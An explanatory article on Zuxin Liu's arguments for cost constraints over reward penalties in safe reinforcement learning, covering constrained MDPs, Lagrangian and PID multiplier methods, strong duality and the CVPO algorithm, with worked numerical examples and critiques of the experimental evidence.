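# Zuxin Liu's views on constraint satisfaction versus reward shaping in safe reinforcement learning

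## What is the choice between a safety constraint and a reward penalty, and who is Zuxin Liu?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward scores the result. Over many attempts, the program shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) also requires the program to keep unsafe behaviour within a stated limit. An engineer can build this requirement into the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever something unsafe happens, then train as usual. Or the engineer can leave the reward alone, keep a separate tally of unsafe events, and require the tally to stay under a limit. Zuxin Liu is a machine learning researcher who worked on safe RL at Carnegie Mellon University, mainly between 2020 and 2024. He and his co-authors have argued for the separate tally, but they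 also criticise the usual way of enforcing the limit.

### Reward, cost and the cost limit

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a depot yard to a drop-off point, and parts of the yard are hazard zones where forklifts turn. At each time step, the robot observes its state (its position, speed and other sensor readings) and takes an action. Its policy, written π, is the rule that links states to actions, usually with some randomness. The designer assigns a reward to each step, perhaps a small one for progress and a larger one for arriving. The return is the total reward over one trip. Because the robot's choices and the events in the yard are both partly random, training aims to maximize the expected return, written J_r(π), which is the average over many trips. Most formulations multiply a reward that comes t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that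 earlier rewards count for more.

So far the hazard zones appear nowhere, and a robot that maximises J_r(π) will drive through them whenever that is quicker. The remedy in safe RL is a second number, the cost, which records violations separately from the reward. Here it is 1 for each step inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. J_c(π) is the expected total cost of a policy, and the cost limit κ is the largest value of it that the designer will accept. The problem is then:

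maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman and call CMDPs the prevalent formalism in the field. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) also use the framework in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey on which Liu is one of three joint first authors. They call the cost limit, κ, the threshold. They discount the reward but add up the cost without discounting it, so a limit of 2 means two hazardous steps per trip on average. Kushwaha and colleagues discount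 both the reward and the cost.

In an invented example, the robot has three routes. The straight one earns a return of 10 and spends 6 steps in hazard zones. One that skirts the zones earns 8 and spends 2 steps in them. The longest earns 5 and avoids them entirely. With κ = 2, the skirting route solves the constrained problem because it earns the highest return within the limit. The straight route is what Xu and colleagues call a tempting policy, one that earns more than the best safe policy by breaking the limit. They regard such policies as one of the main difficulties of safe RL. Where none exists, the designer can maximise reward and ignore the constraint.

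A limit on expected total cost is a fairly soft requirement. A policy that avoids the hazard zones on nine trips and spends 20 steps in them on the tenth has an average cost of 2, so it meets a limit of 2. Xu and colleagues describe a stricter, state-wise constraint, which caps the cost at every step, and note that it is harder to satisfy and has been studied less. Kushwaha and colleagues say a robot arm's torque limit needs this stricter kind, because exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. They also show how to cap the chance of an accident within the ordinary framework. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is essentially the probability of failure. Unless they say otherwise, Xu and colleagues mean the softer constraint on the whole trip.

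### Penalties, fixed and learned

The alternative folds the cost into the reward:

maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π), with λ fixed

Here λ is the penalty weight, a price per unit of cost. In practice the robot receives r − λc at each step in place of r, and any standard learning algorithm can take over from there, which is a large part of the appeal. The scores of the three routes depend on the price:

| Route | No penalty | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
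|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 8.2 | 4 | −2 |
| Skirting | 8 | 7.4 | 6 | 4 |
| Long way round | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The skirting route is best at any weight between 0.5 and 1.5. At a lower weight the robot drives straight through, and at a higher one it takes the long way round. The formula does not include the cost limit, so a designer who wants at most two hazardous steps has to find a suitable weight by experiment. The suitable range also scales with the returns, so doubling them all changes it to 1 to 3.

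A Lagrangian method keeps the penalty and lets the limit set its size. Its objective is

J_r(π) + λ(κ − J_c(π))

and training maximises this over policies while minimising it over λ ≥ 0. For any fixed λ the term λκ is a constant, so the policy's side of the problem is exactly the penalised objective above. What is new is that λ, now called the multiplier, moves during training. In the version that Kushwaha and colleagues derive, each update adds α(J_c(π) − κ) to λ, where α is a small step size. The penalty grows while the policy breaks the limit and shrinks when there is slack.

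Suppose λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1 in the robot example. The robot learns the straight route, which exceeds the limit by 4 steps, so λ rises to 0.4. The straight route still scores higher, at 7.6 against 7.2, so λ rises again, to 0.8. The skirting route then scores higher, at 6.4 against 5.2, and its cost equals the limit, so λ stops changing. Real training is messier because the multiplier changes before the policy has fully adapted to its previous value, and the learner has to estimate the cost from a limited number of trips.

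So constraints and penalties overlap. A Lagrangian method solves a constrained problem with a penalty, but it adjusts the penalty's weight to meet the limit, whereas a person chooses the weight of a fixed penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, solving for the best multiplier also solves the constrained problem, though the solution may be a mixture of policies. If the robot's limit is lowered to κ = 1, for example, its best policy is to take the skirting route on half its trips and the long way round on the other half, for an average return of 6.5 at an average cost of 1. No fixed penalty singles out that mixture. At λ = 1.5 the two routes score the same, and so does every mixture of them, including those that break the limit.

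Both kinds of penalty are reward shaping in the broad sense, which covers any change to the reward that steers learning. The term also has an older, narrower meaning. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer picks a function Φ of the state, such as minus the distance to the drop-off point, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over a whole trip, the discounted additions cancel in pairs. If Φ is zero at the end of the trip, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and that amount is the same for every route. The additions therefore give the robot earlier hints about where to go without changing which policy is best. A safety penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so it subtracts 6λ from the straight route's reward and nothing from the long one's.

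Liu's safe RL papers mostly refer to penalties and to combining reward and cost. "Reward shaping" is a fair label for what they argue against if it means such safety penalties. The case for a separate cost limit is not an argument against potential-based shaping, which a designer could add to the reward inside a CMDP.

### When the limit has to hold

The formula doesn't specify which policy must satisfy the constraint. A robot goes through a long series of policies (π₁, π₂, ...) as it learns, and most of the early ones are bad. Xu and colleagues distinguish safe deployment, where only the final policy has to satisfy the constraint, from safe exploration, where every policy in the series has to. Safe deployment is enough if the robot trains in a simulator, where a forklift can't injure anyone, but if it trains in the real yard, violations during training matter as much as those afterwards.

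Safe exploration is much harder than safe deployment. Xu and colleagues observe that it is difficult to guarantee without some prior knowledge of the system, the constraints or the environment. Many of the methods they review for it borrow from control theory, where engineers have a model of the machine to work from. Their survey takes safe deployment as its default, which matters when reading results in this literature because a method can count as safe based on its final policy, even if it violated constraints many times during training. Kushwaha and colleagues, however, include safety during both training and deployment in the goal of safe RL.

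Safe RL methods also differ in where the experience comes from. In online learning, the robot gathers experience by acting while it learns. Some online methods are off-policy, so they reuse experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy, but the robot still collects more. Offline safe RL uses no new interaction. The learner gets a cost limit and a fixed set of recordings, say a year of logged trips by human drivers, and has to produce a policy from them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present this approach as a way to satisfy safety requirements throughout the learning process. The learner cannot drive into a hazard zone during training because it does not drive. This does not guarantee that the finished policy will respect the limit, and somebody still had to collect the recordings.

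### Liu's work and what survives of his views

Liu earned his master's degree and doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, focusing on machine learning and embodied agents, according to Salesforce's undated staff profile, *Zuxin Liu*. His most frequent collaborator there was Ding Zhao, who leads the university's Safe AI Laboratory. Zhao aims for AI that is robust, safe and generalizable, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ding Zhao*. The earliest papers in dblp's bibliography, *Zuxin Liu*, are more about robots and cars than about learning, and cover how a robot maps its surroundings and where to mount the laser sensors on a self-driving car.

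Liu's safe RL papers begin in 2020 with a method for planning under constraints using a learned model of the environment. The survey appeared in 2022, as did *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in which Liu, Cen and colleagues proposed an algorithm called CVPO as a replacement for Lagrangian training. Two of that paper's authors worked at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. 2023 was the busiest year. Besides the benchmark, dblp lists papers from that year on safe policies under corrupted sensor readings, off-policy data, offline learning, and policies that can adapt to different cost limits. More safe RL papers followed in 2024, including one on handling several constraints at once.

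By then Liu was already moving to another field. From February 2024 the list includes many papers on language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to call software tools and carry out tasks. The bibliography *Zuxin Liu* runs to November 2025 and lists at least 65 papers, and nearly all its 2025 entries concern language models or agents. His Salesforce profile describes him as a research scientist who works on agents and on training xLAM, the company's family of models for taking actions. The profile is probably out of date. In a footnote to *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) write that Liu contributed "while at Salesforce AI Research", which implies that he has left. The footnote gives no new employer.

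Liu's views on constraints and penalties have to come from the papers, a conference poster and the public code, which includes *DSRL*, a collection of recorded datasets for offline safe RL. Talks add little. The programme of an ICML workshop on safe learning for autonomous driving lists *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Robust Planning* (Liu and Zhao, 2022) without an abstract. The slides for *xLAM* (Zhu and Liu, 2025), prepared for a language-technology conference, are about language-model agents.

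Zhao is a co-author of all of Liu's safe RL papers. Liu is the sole first author of six, including CVPO and the benchmark, and in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work. Those six papers and the survey are the best evidence of what he thinks. But several people agreed to publish the claims in a joint paper's introduction, often to motivate the method that follows.

The 2026 paper concerns agents that can consult a user while working on a task, where more consultation improves the answers but tries the user's patience. Yao and colleagues first used a penalised objective, task reward minus a weight times the number of times the agent involves the user. They tested three weights and found that tuning did not improve the trade-off. The penalty could reduce the burden on the user, but it could also hurt performance by discouraging the agent from gathering information.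 This is close to the objection to fixed penalties in the safe RL papers. Instead of limiting user contact, though, they set the weight to zero, trained the agent on examples of better questioning and planning, and then added narrower penalties, such as a deduction whenever the agent involves the user on two consecutive turns. They call this reward shaping. The paper suggests that Liu does not object to penalties as such, but it is weak evidence of a change of mind, because he is the fifth of nine authors and the subject is convenience, not safety.

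## Why does Liu prefer a cost limit to a penalty in the reward?

Liu's earliest argument for keeping safety out of the reward is that the task reward and the safety penalty can conflict. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a drawing of a robot near flames, where the reward and the penalty push it in opposite directions. If the learner simply adds the two together, they argue, the robot may oscillate at the edge of the fire. They conclude that some applications are better off with separate specifications for safety and performance, since balancing the two in one number is difficult and depends on the domain. The paper doesn't measure the oscillation. For evidence of unstable performance, it cites the 2019 paper by Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, a set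 of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs.

Xu and colleagues write in their 2022 survey that choosing λ by hand is hard and can lead to suboptimal solutions, because small changes in λ affect whether the policy satisfies the constraint.

The delivery robot had this problem with its three routes. In an example with larger numbers, the cost limit is 10 and there are three possible policies. Policy A earns a reward of 10 at no cost, B earns 16 at a cost of 10, and C earns 20 at a cost of 30. B earns the most reward within the limit, but a penalty selects it only if the penalty weight λ is between 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.1, the learner picks C, whose cost is three times the limit. At 0.7, it picks A and gives up 6 points of reward for more safety than the limit requires. Multiplying every reward by ten moves the range to between 2 and 6, so a weight of 0.4, which used to select B,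 now selects C, even though the cost limit is still 10.

Learned penalties have a scaling problem too, though a milder one. After the rescaling, a Lagrangian method would still aim for a cost of 10, but its multiplier would have to rise ten times as far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, devised a version that does not depend on the relative scales of reward and cost.

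C is a tempting policy, and Xu and colleagues warn that a learner maximising reward has to update carefully to avoid drifting towards such policies. The existence of tempting policies shows that reward alone isn't enough, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer constraints to penalties, because a penalty with any λ above 0.2 also rules out C. A Lagrangian learner is just as vulnerable to drifting towards C while its multiplier is low.

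### The 2020 planning experiment

Liu and colleagues compared separation with penalties in Safety Gym. A robot has to reach a goal circle without entering hazard zones or touching fragile vases, and each step in violation adds a cost of 1. At each step, the robot samples sequences of eight actions, predicts where each sequence leads and carries out the first action of the best one. It uses data to train a group of four or five neural networks to predict its movement and a separate classifier to predict which states are unsafe.

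The planner builds on the cross-entropy method, which draws 500 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best 12, fits a new distribution to them and draws again, for about eight rounds. The robust version first discards sequences that are unsafe in the worst case across the networks, then ranks the rest by reward. If none remain, it keeps the 12 sequences with the lowest predicted cost. The two comparison methods use the same learned models but subtract a large penalty from the reward for each predicted violation. One is the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other is random shooting, which in its standard form draws many random sequences (here 5,000) and takes the best.

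The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, with three random seeds for each method. Point and Car are two simulated robots, and the level 2 tasks have more obstacles.

| Task | Robust planner | Penalised cross-entropy | Penalised random shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
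| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner had 3 to 15 times fewer violations than the penalised cross-entropy planner, at a slightly lower reward. The lower reward doesn't count against it because the paper's ranking compares methods on cost first and uses reward only to break ties.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to what happens close to a hazard. If only 4 of the 500 sampled sequences were safe, the robust planner would fit its next distribution to those 4. The penalised planner always keeps 12, so it would also keep 8 unsafe sequences, however large the penalty. If the safe sequences steer left (−1) and the unsafe ones steer right (+1), the robust planner would centre its next round on −1 and the penalised planner on +0.33. More than half of the penalised planner's new samples would then head for the hazard again.

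This weakness is real, but it comes from averaging a fixed number of samples. A penalised planner could avoid it by averaging fewer samples or by weighting each by its score. The explanation also doesn't account for the last column of the table, where random shooting, which does no averaging, broke the constraints about as often as the penalised cross-entropy planner did.

Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues say that the rival methods sacrificed safety to gain reward. A planner can do this only if the penalty is small enough for the reward to outweigh it, so a larger λ might have narrowed the gap. The paper describes λ only as "a large positive value" and reports no results for other values, although its appendix varies the cost limit for two model-free constrained methods.

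The planners also discounted future costs differently. The robust planner used a discount of 0.4 per step for cost and 0.98 for reward, while the penalised cross-entropy planner used 0.98 for the two combined. A violation five steps later counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one at 0.4, compared with about 90% at 0.98. When every sequence looks unsafe, the robust planner therefore ranks those that delay the violation much higher, which leaves time to replan. The paper does not test how much this contributed.

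The robust planner looks for plans with no violations, which is closer to a constraint on every step than to a cost limit in the usual CMDP sense. The paper also criticizes Lagrangian methods for needing a target violation rate in advance. The experiment supports separating cost from reward in this kind of planner, but it is much weaker evidence about penalties in general.

### How sensitive are results to the weight?

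Other researchers have run the sweeps that the 2020 paper lacks. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot maximised its reward and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that recalculates the penalty at every update, got close to the cost limit. Achiam tried only one other weight, 50, so some value between 1 and 5 may well have worked. If so, the usable range spans less than a factor of five, similar to the factor of three in the invented example.

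Recent results are more mixed:

- In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava. With the penalty in the reward, even the smallest of eight non-zero weights, 0.01, cut visits to the lava almost to the minimum. Applying the weights later in the calculation, to estimates of how much better than average each action was, got the agent to the goal more often. So the effect of a weight depends on where in the algorithm it enters, as well as on its size.
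- *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) swept eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and picked the safest one that didn't clearly reduce the return. The rule gave 0.3 in one environment and 1 in another, which is a fairly small difference.
- *MC-CPO* (2026), on tutoring software that earns reward for keeping students engaged, varied the size of the penalty from 0.05 to 5 in its larger experiments and found that it made no difference. This goes against the claim of sensitivity. It isn't necessarily good news for penalties, since the paper also warns that the reward for engagement can outweigh them.

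The clearest comparison comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, 15 did. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest. They admit that a finer sweep might well find a weight that works, somewhere between 1 and 2.15, but they object to how much computation the search takes, because each trial is a full training run.

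### Does a suitable weight always exist?

A defender of penalties could accept all this and reply that the right weight exists, so finding it is ordinary tuning. This reply is based on a theorem by Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. It concerns the highest value of J_r(π) + λ(κ − J_c(π)) that any policy can reach for a given weight λ. This value is never lower than the best reward within the limit, because the added term is zero or positive for any policy that respects the limit. They prove that the two are equal for the best choice of λ, a property called strong duality. The conditions are mild: rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must keep its cost strictly below the limit.

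The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is a third whose reward and cost are a weighted average of theirs. The curve of best reward against cost limit is therefore concave, so every point on it is optimal for some weight. Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits express the same set of trade-offs. This is probably the main objection to Liu's position, since it implies that setting a cost limit is just another way of choosing λ.

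But the theorem only equates the optimal values of the two problems, which doesn't guarantee that they produce the same policy. If B in the example earned 13 instead, still at a cost of 10, it would beat A only when λ is below 0.3 and beat C only when λ is above 0.35, so no weight would select it. A learner that may randomise can do slightly better than B by using A on two-thirds of trips and C on the rest, which earns 13.3 on average at an average cost of 10. The theorem holds here with λ = 1/3, but A and C tie at that weight, as two of the robot's routes did, so a learner that maximises the penalised reward could settle on C, at three times the limit. If the designer wants one predictable policy with no mixing, the best choice is B, which a search under a cost limit can find but a search under a fixed weight can't.

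The researchers who proved the theorem also published this caveat. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. If the weight on either region is too high, the agent stays there for good. If both are too low, it spends half its time in the third place and neglects at least one region. At the single setting in between, every policy scores the same, including the right one. They say such cases aren't contrived, because constrained problems often need a randomised policy, whereas a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that isn't random.

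Their caveat also applies to Lagrangian methods, which in such cases keep switching between policies and never settle on a good one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the multiplier keep changing after training, so that the agent meets its requirements on average over time. So the answer to the duality objection supports stating the problem as a constraint, but not the usual way of solving it.

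Strong duality can also fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows the environment's probabilities only to within a range and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. The constrained problem and its dual then have different optimal values, but the two values are equal when the probabilities are known exactly.

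The practical argument still holds even where a suitable λ exists. Paternain and colleagues themselves say that constraints are often considerably simpler to specify, because there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the cost of the resulting policy. Ramirez and colleagues add that a stated limit helps with accountability, since anyone can check whether a policy meets it, and raising it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They confine the argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for soft preferences, which would presumably include the user's patience in the 2026 paper that Liu co-authored.

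### Penalties on the excess

So far the penalty has applied to every unit of cost. A different family of methods penalises only the cost above the limit:

maximise J_r(π) − λ max(J_c(π) − κ, 0)

In the original example, B now keeps its 16 points and A its 10, while C scores 20 − 20λ. B wins at any weight above 0.2. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises this threshold to 2, so a designer who starts with a large weight may not need to change it. The formula also works with the altered B if the learner may randomise, because any weight above 1/3 then selects exactly the mixture of A and C that costs 10.

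Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, prove in general that a penalty proportional to the excess, the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, gives the exact solution to the constrained problem if its weight is larger than the best multiplier. Their method uses a penalty proportional to the excess near the limit and to its square far from the limit, and raises the weight during training. They report higher rewards and better constraint satisfaction than the methods they compare it with, and they prefer it to learned multipliers partly because those tend to oscillate.

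The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each weight, which real training may not do. Gao and colleagues note that an excessive penalty produces a timid policy that fails to explore. *PPO-EAL* (2026), which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty, tested penalties up to 100 times its baseline on a four-legged robot. It warns that a very large penalty can overwhelm the learning signal and make the corrections oscillate.

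*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) found a similar trade-off in language models. A fixed weight of 30 kept every response within the safety limit, including responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into unsafe answers. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 brought only about half of the unsafe jailbreak responses under the limit. But the fixed weight also suppressed useful answers that were close to the limit. Because the fixed weight was at least three times as large as the varying one, it's unclear from this comparison whether fixing the weight or raising it caused the difference.

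These methods challenge Lagrangian training more than they challenge Liu's preference for a separate limit, because they still state a limit and tally cost separately from reward. The formula contains κ and needs an estimate of total cost, so a designer can't simply subtract it from the reward at each step.

### The earlier proposal

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at OpenAI, took this position before Liu. In 2019 they proposed that the field adopt constrained RL as its standard formalism for safe exploration, and Achiam explains why in his thesis. Safety engineers work by keeping a system away from hazards, and a constraint expresses this naturally. The penalty weight that would produce a desired level of safety can't be calculated before training. Even a weight that leads to a safe final policy doesn't ensure safety during training. Finally, most safety requirements have a point beyond which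 lowering the cost no longer makes the system safer in any useful sense, and a cost limit can specify that point in a way that a weighted sum can't.

Liu and his co-authors share the complaint about weights, and they ran their 2020 experiment on the benchmark released with the proposal. They mainly add the argument about conflicting signals, the idea of tempting policies, and a planner that keeps reward and cost separate.

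Cost limits are also open to a criticism that Achiam discusses. Somebody still has to define the cost, and a badly chosen cost can produce an unsafe policy just as a badly chosen reward can, so constraints may only move the specification problem elsewhere. Achiam replies that designers could learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. He also conjectures that costs would transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. The 2020 planner learns to predict violations from data, but the labels come from Safety Gym.

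## What does Liu say is wrong with Lagrangian methods, and does his alternative fix it?

A Lagrangian method spares the designer from choosing a penalty weight, but someone still has to choose how fast the multiplier λ changes. In the 2022 paper that introduced CVPO, Liu and colleagues argue that this choice is critical and a common source of unstable training. Suppose the policy is fixed and we minimise J_r(π) + λ(κ − J_c(π)) over λ. The best λ is infinite if the policy's cost J_c(π) is above the limit κ, because the bracket is then negative, and zero if the cost is below the limit. With a limit of 10, the best λ is therefore infinite at a cost of 10.1 and zero at 9.9. In practice the learner takes a small step towards whichever extreme applies, so training depends heavily on the step size.

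Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result for a multiplier with a maximum value, but note that it holds only while the policy is fixed. Once the policy adapts to λ, its cost falls as λ rises, and an intermediate λ can be best. So the formula explains why λ has no stable value at any one update, but the swings in training also depend on how the policy and λ react to each other.

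Liu and colleagues also object that each change in λ changes the objective the policy is trained to maximise. Their other complaint is that Lagrangian methods depend on accurate cost estimates for the current policy, which are harder to get in off-policy learning because much of the data comes from earlier policies. Practitioners know well that these methods are sensitive to their settings. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe RL library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting value or step size for λ can lead to low reward, and that a small one can lead to violations.

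### How the multiplier swings, and the standard remedy

In an invented example, the cost limit is 10 and a policy fully trained at a given λ would have a cost of 30 − 20λ, so the right multiplier is 1. Between updates of λ, training moves the policy's cost only halfway to that value. The plain method uses the usual update with a step size of 0.05. The last two columns show a modified rule.

| Update | Plain λ | Plain cost | Modified λ | Modified cost |
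|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.50 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 10 | 1.38 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 5 | 1.16 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.02 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 0.98 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 10 | 0.98 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 11.3 | 0.99 | 10.1 |

Under the plain rule, the cost reaches the limit at the second update, but by then λ has risen to 1.5 because of the earlier violations. The cost then drops to half the limit, λ falls too far in response, and the policy breaks the limit again. A step size of 0.01 would avoid most of the swing, but the cost would still be 12.8 after eight updates.

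Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering. The plain update is integral control, which reacts only to the accumulated error, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates. They replaced it with PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), a very common technique in industry:

λ = K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of the excess, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. If the formula gives a negative value, λ is set to zero. The modified columns in the table use K_I = 0.05, K_P = 0.025 and no derivative term. The proportional term makes λ react immediately to a violation and ease off as soon as the violation shrinks.

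In their tests on Safety Gym, raising K_I alone eventually removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at moderate K_I and kept the reward high. The derivative term stopped the cost from overshooting the limit.

*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. On one task the PID method had a mean cost of 13.7, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more. Better control of λ doesn't address this weakness, which comes from limiting the average. Researchers are still working on controllers, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes one that includes the plain and PID rules as special cases.

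### How CVPO works

CVPO still has a multiplier, λ, but it solves for a new value on each batch of data instead of adjusting the old one. Liu and colleagues derive CVPO by treating safe RL as an inference problem. They assume the robot goes on to succeed at its task and infer which of the safe actions it most likely took. They do this with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between an E-step and an M-step.

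In the E-step, the learner draws a batch of states from past experience and samples several actions in each. Two neural networks, called critics, estimate each action's expected future reward, Q_r(s, a), and expected future cost, Q_c(s, a). The learner then looks for new action probabilities, q, that maximise the expected Q_r under two conditions. The expected Q_c, averaged over the batch, must stay within the cost limit, and q must stay close to the current policy π. The second condition defines a trust region by capping the KL divergence between q and π, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

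Because q is a list of probabilities with no neural network behind it, this problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. The solution is:

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η)

Here η controls how sharply q favours the better actions. The solver finds λ and η together by minimising a convex function of the two.

Take one state with three equally likely actions, and fix η at 2 to keep the arithmetic simple:

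| Action | Q_r | Q_c | π | q at λ = 0 | q at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Steady | 8 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Expected reward | | | 7.33 | 9.27 | 7.58 |
| Expected cost | | | 2.67 | 4.75 | 2.42 |

If the limit is 3, the solution is λ ≈ 0.74, which gives an expected cost of 3 and raises the expected reward from 7.33 to about 8.05. The all-or-nothing problem disappears because q changes smoothly with λ, so some finite λ meets the limit exactly, and finding it doesn't require choosing a step size.

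The E-step produces probabilities only for the sampled states and actions. In the M-step, the learner trains the policy network to reproduce them, weighting each sampled action in proportion to q. This is ordinary supervised learning with fixed targets, so λ stays fixed while the network trains. A second trust region keeps the network close to its previous version. When Liu and colleagues removed it, reward fell on two tasks and the robot failed to meet the limit on a third. Their code enforces this trust region with multipliers updated by gradient steps. CVPO therefore still has multiplier step sizes to tune, although these multipliers control how fast the policy changes, not how much weight cost gets.

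### What the guarantees assume

The E-step is certain to find the best q only if some choice of action probabilities within the trust region keeps the cost strictly below the limit. If none does, λ grows without bound, as it did in the diagnosis. This could plausibly happen early in training, if the policy is very unsafe. Liu and colleagues say it rarely happens in practice, because the designer can make the E-step's trust region large and the M-step's much smaller.

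The difference in size also lets CVPO recover from a bad update. If the old policy was within the limit and the M-step's trust region is smaller than the E-step's, the next E-step can still reach the old policy even after the worst possible M-step, so the solver can find a safe q again. For policies that draw actions from a bell-shaped distribution, the paper extends this to two bad updates in a row, provided the M-step's region is less than an eighth the size of the E-step's.

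These results concern q, and the network only approximates q. For the network itself there is a worst-case bound. After an update from a safe policy, its cost is at most

κ + [(1 − γ) + √(2ε)γ] δ / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the M-step's trust region and δ is the largest change in expected future cost, at any one state, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old one's. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the excess can be up to about 540 times δ, so the bound is too loose to reassure anyone about a particular robot.

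The E-step also assumes the critics' estimates are correct. If Q_c were 20% too low in the example, an E-step with a limit of 3 would choose actions with a real cost of 3.75. The limit itself is also approximate, because the method converts a limit on the whole trip into one on discounted future cost by assuming that violations are equally likely at every step. A robot may meet most of its hazards in one part of the route.

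### The CVPO experiments

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each method. In one task, a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle but must stay between two boundaries. In the others, a point robot or a car must reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles, some of which move. The team compared CVPO with three popular off-policy algorithms that used PID-controlled multipliers, which made the test fairer than the plain update would have. They also compared it with CPO and two Lagrangian methods that, like CPO, are on-policy, meaning they learn only from fresh experience.

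CVPO stayed closer to the cost limit than the other off-policy methods while earning high reward. It reached the same reward as the on-policy methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations, but much of that gap may come from reusing data. An on-policy method discards its experience after each update, so it needs far more driving, and therefore more collisions, to learn the same thing. The comparison with off-policy methods, which also reuse data, is better evidence about the Lagrange multiplier, and there Liu and his coauthors claim only better constraint satisfaction and stability.

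The tasks were also easier than the standard ones. To save computation, the researchers shortened the episodes and fixed the layout of goals and obstacles in the goal tasks, where Safety Gym normally draws a new layout each time. They say CVPO works on the original tasks too, but may need different settings and much longer training. They acknowledge that CVPO runs more slowly because it solves a convex problem at every E-step, and that better estimates of future violations remain an important research topic.

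Liu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that CVPO satisfies the constraint state by state, while the rival methods satisfy it only on average. Their evidence is a box plot of costs over the last 20% of training. The plotted costs are totals for whole episodes, so they don't show what happened in individual states. CVPO's third quartile is below the limit, but up to a quarter of its costs could still exceed it.

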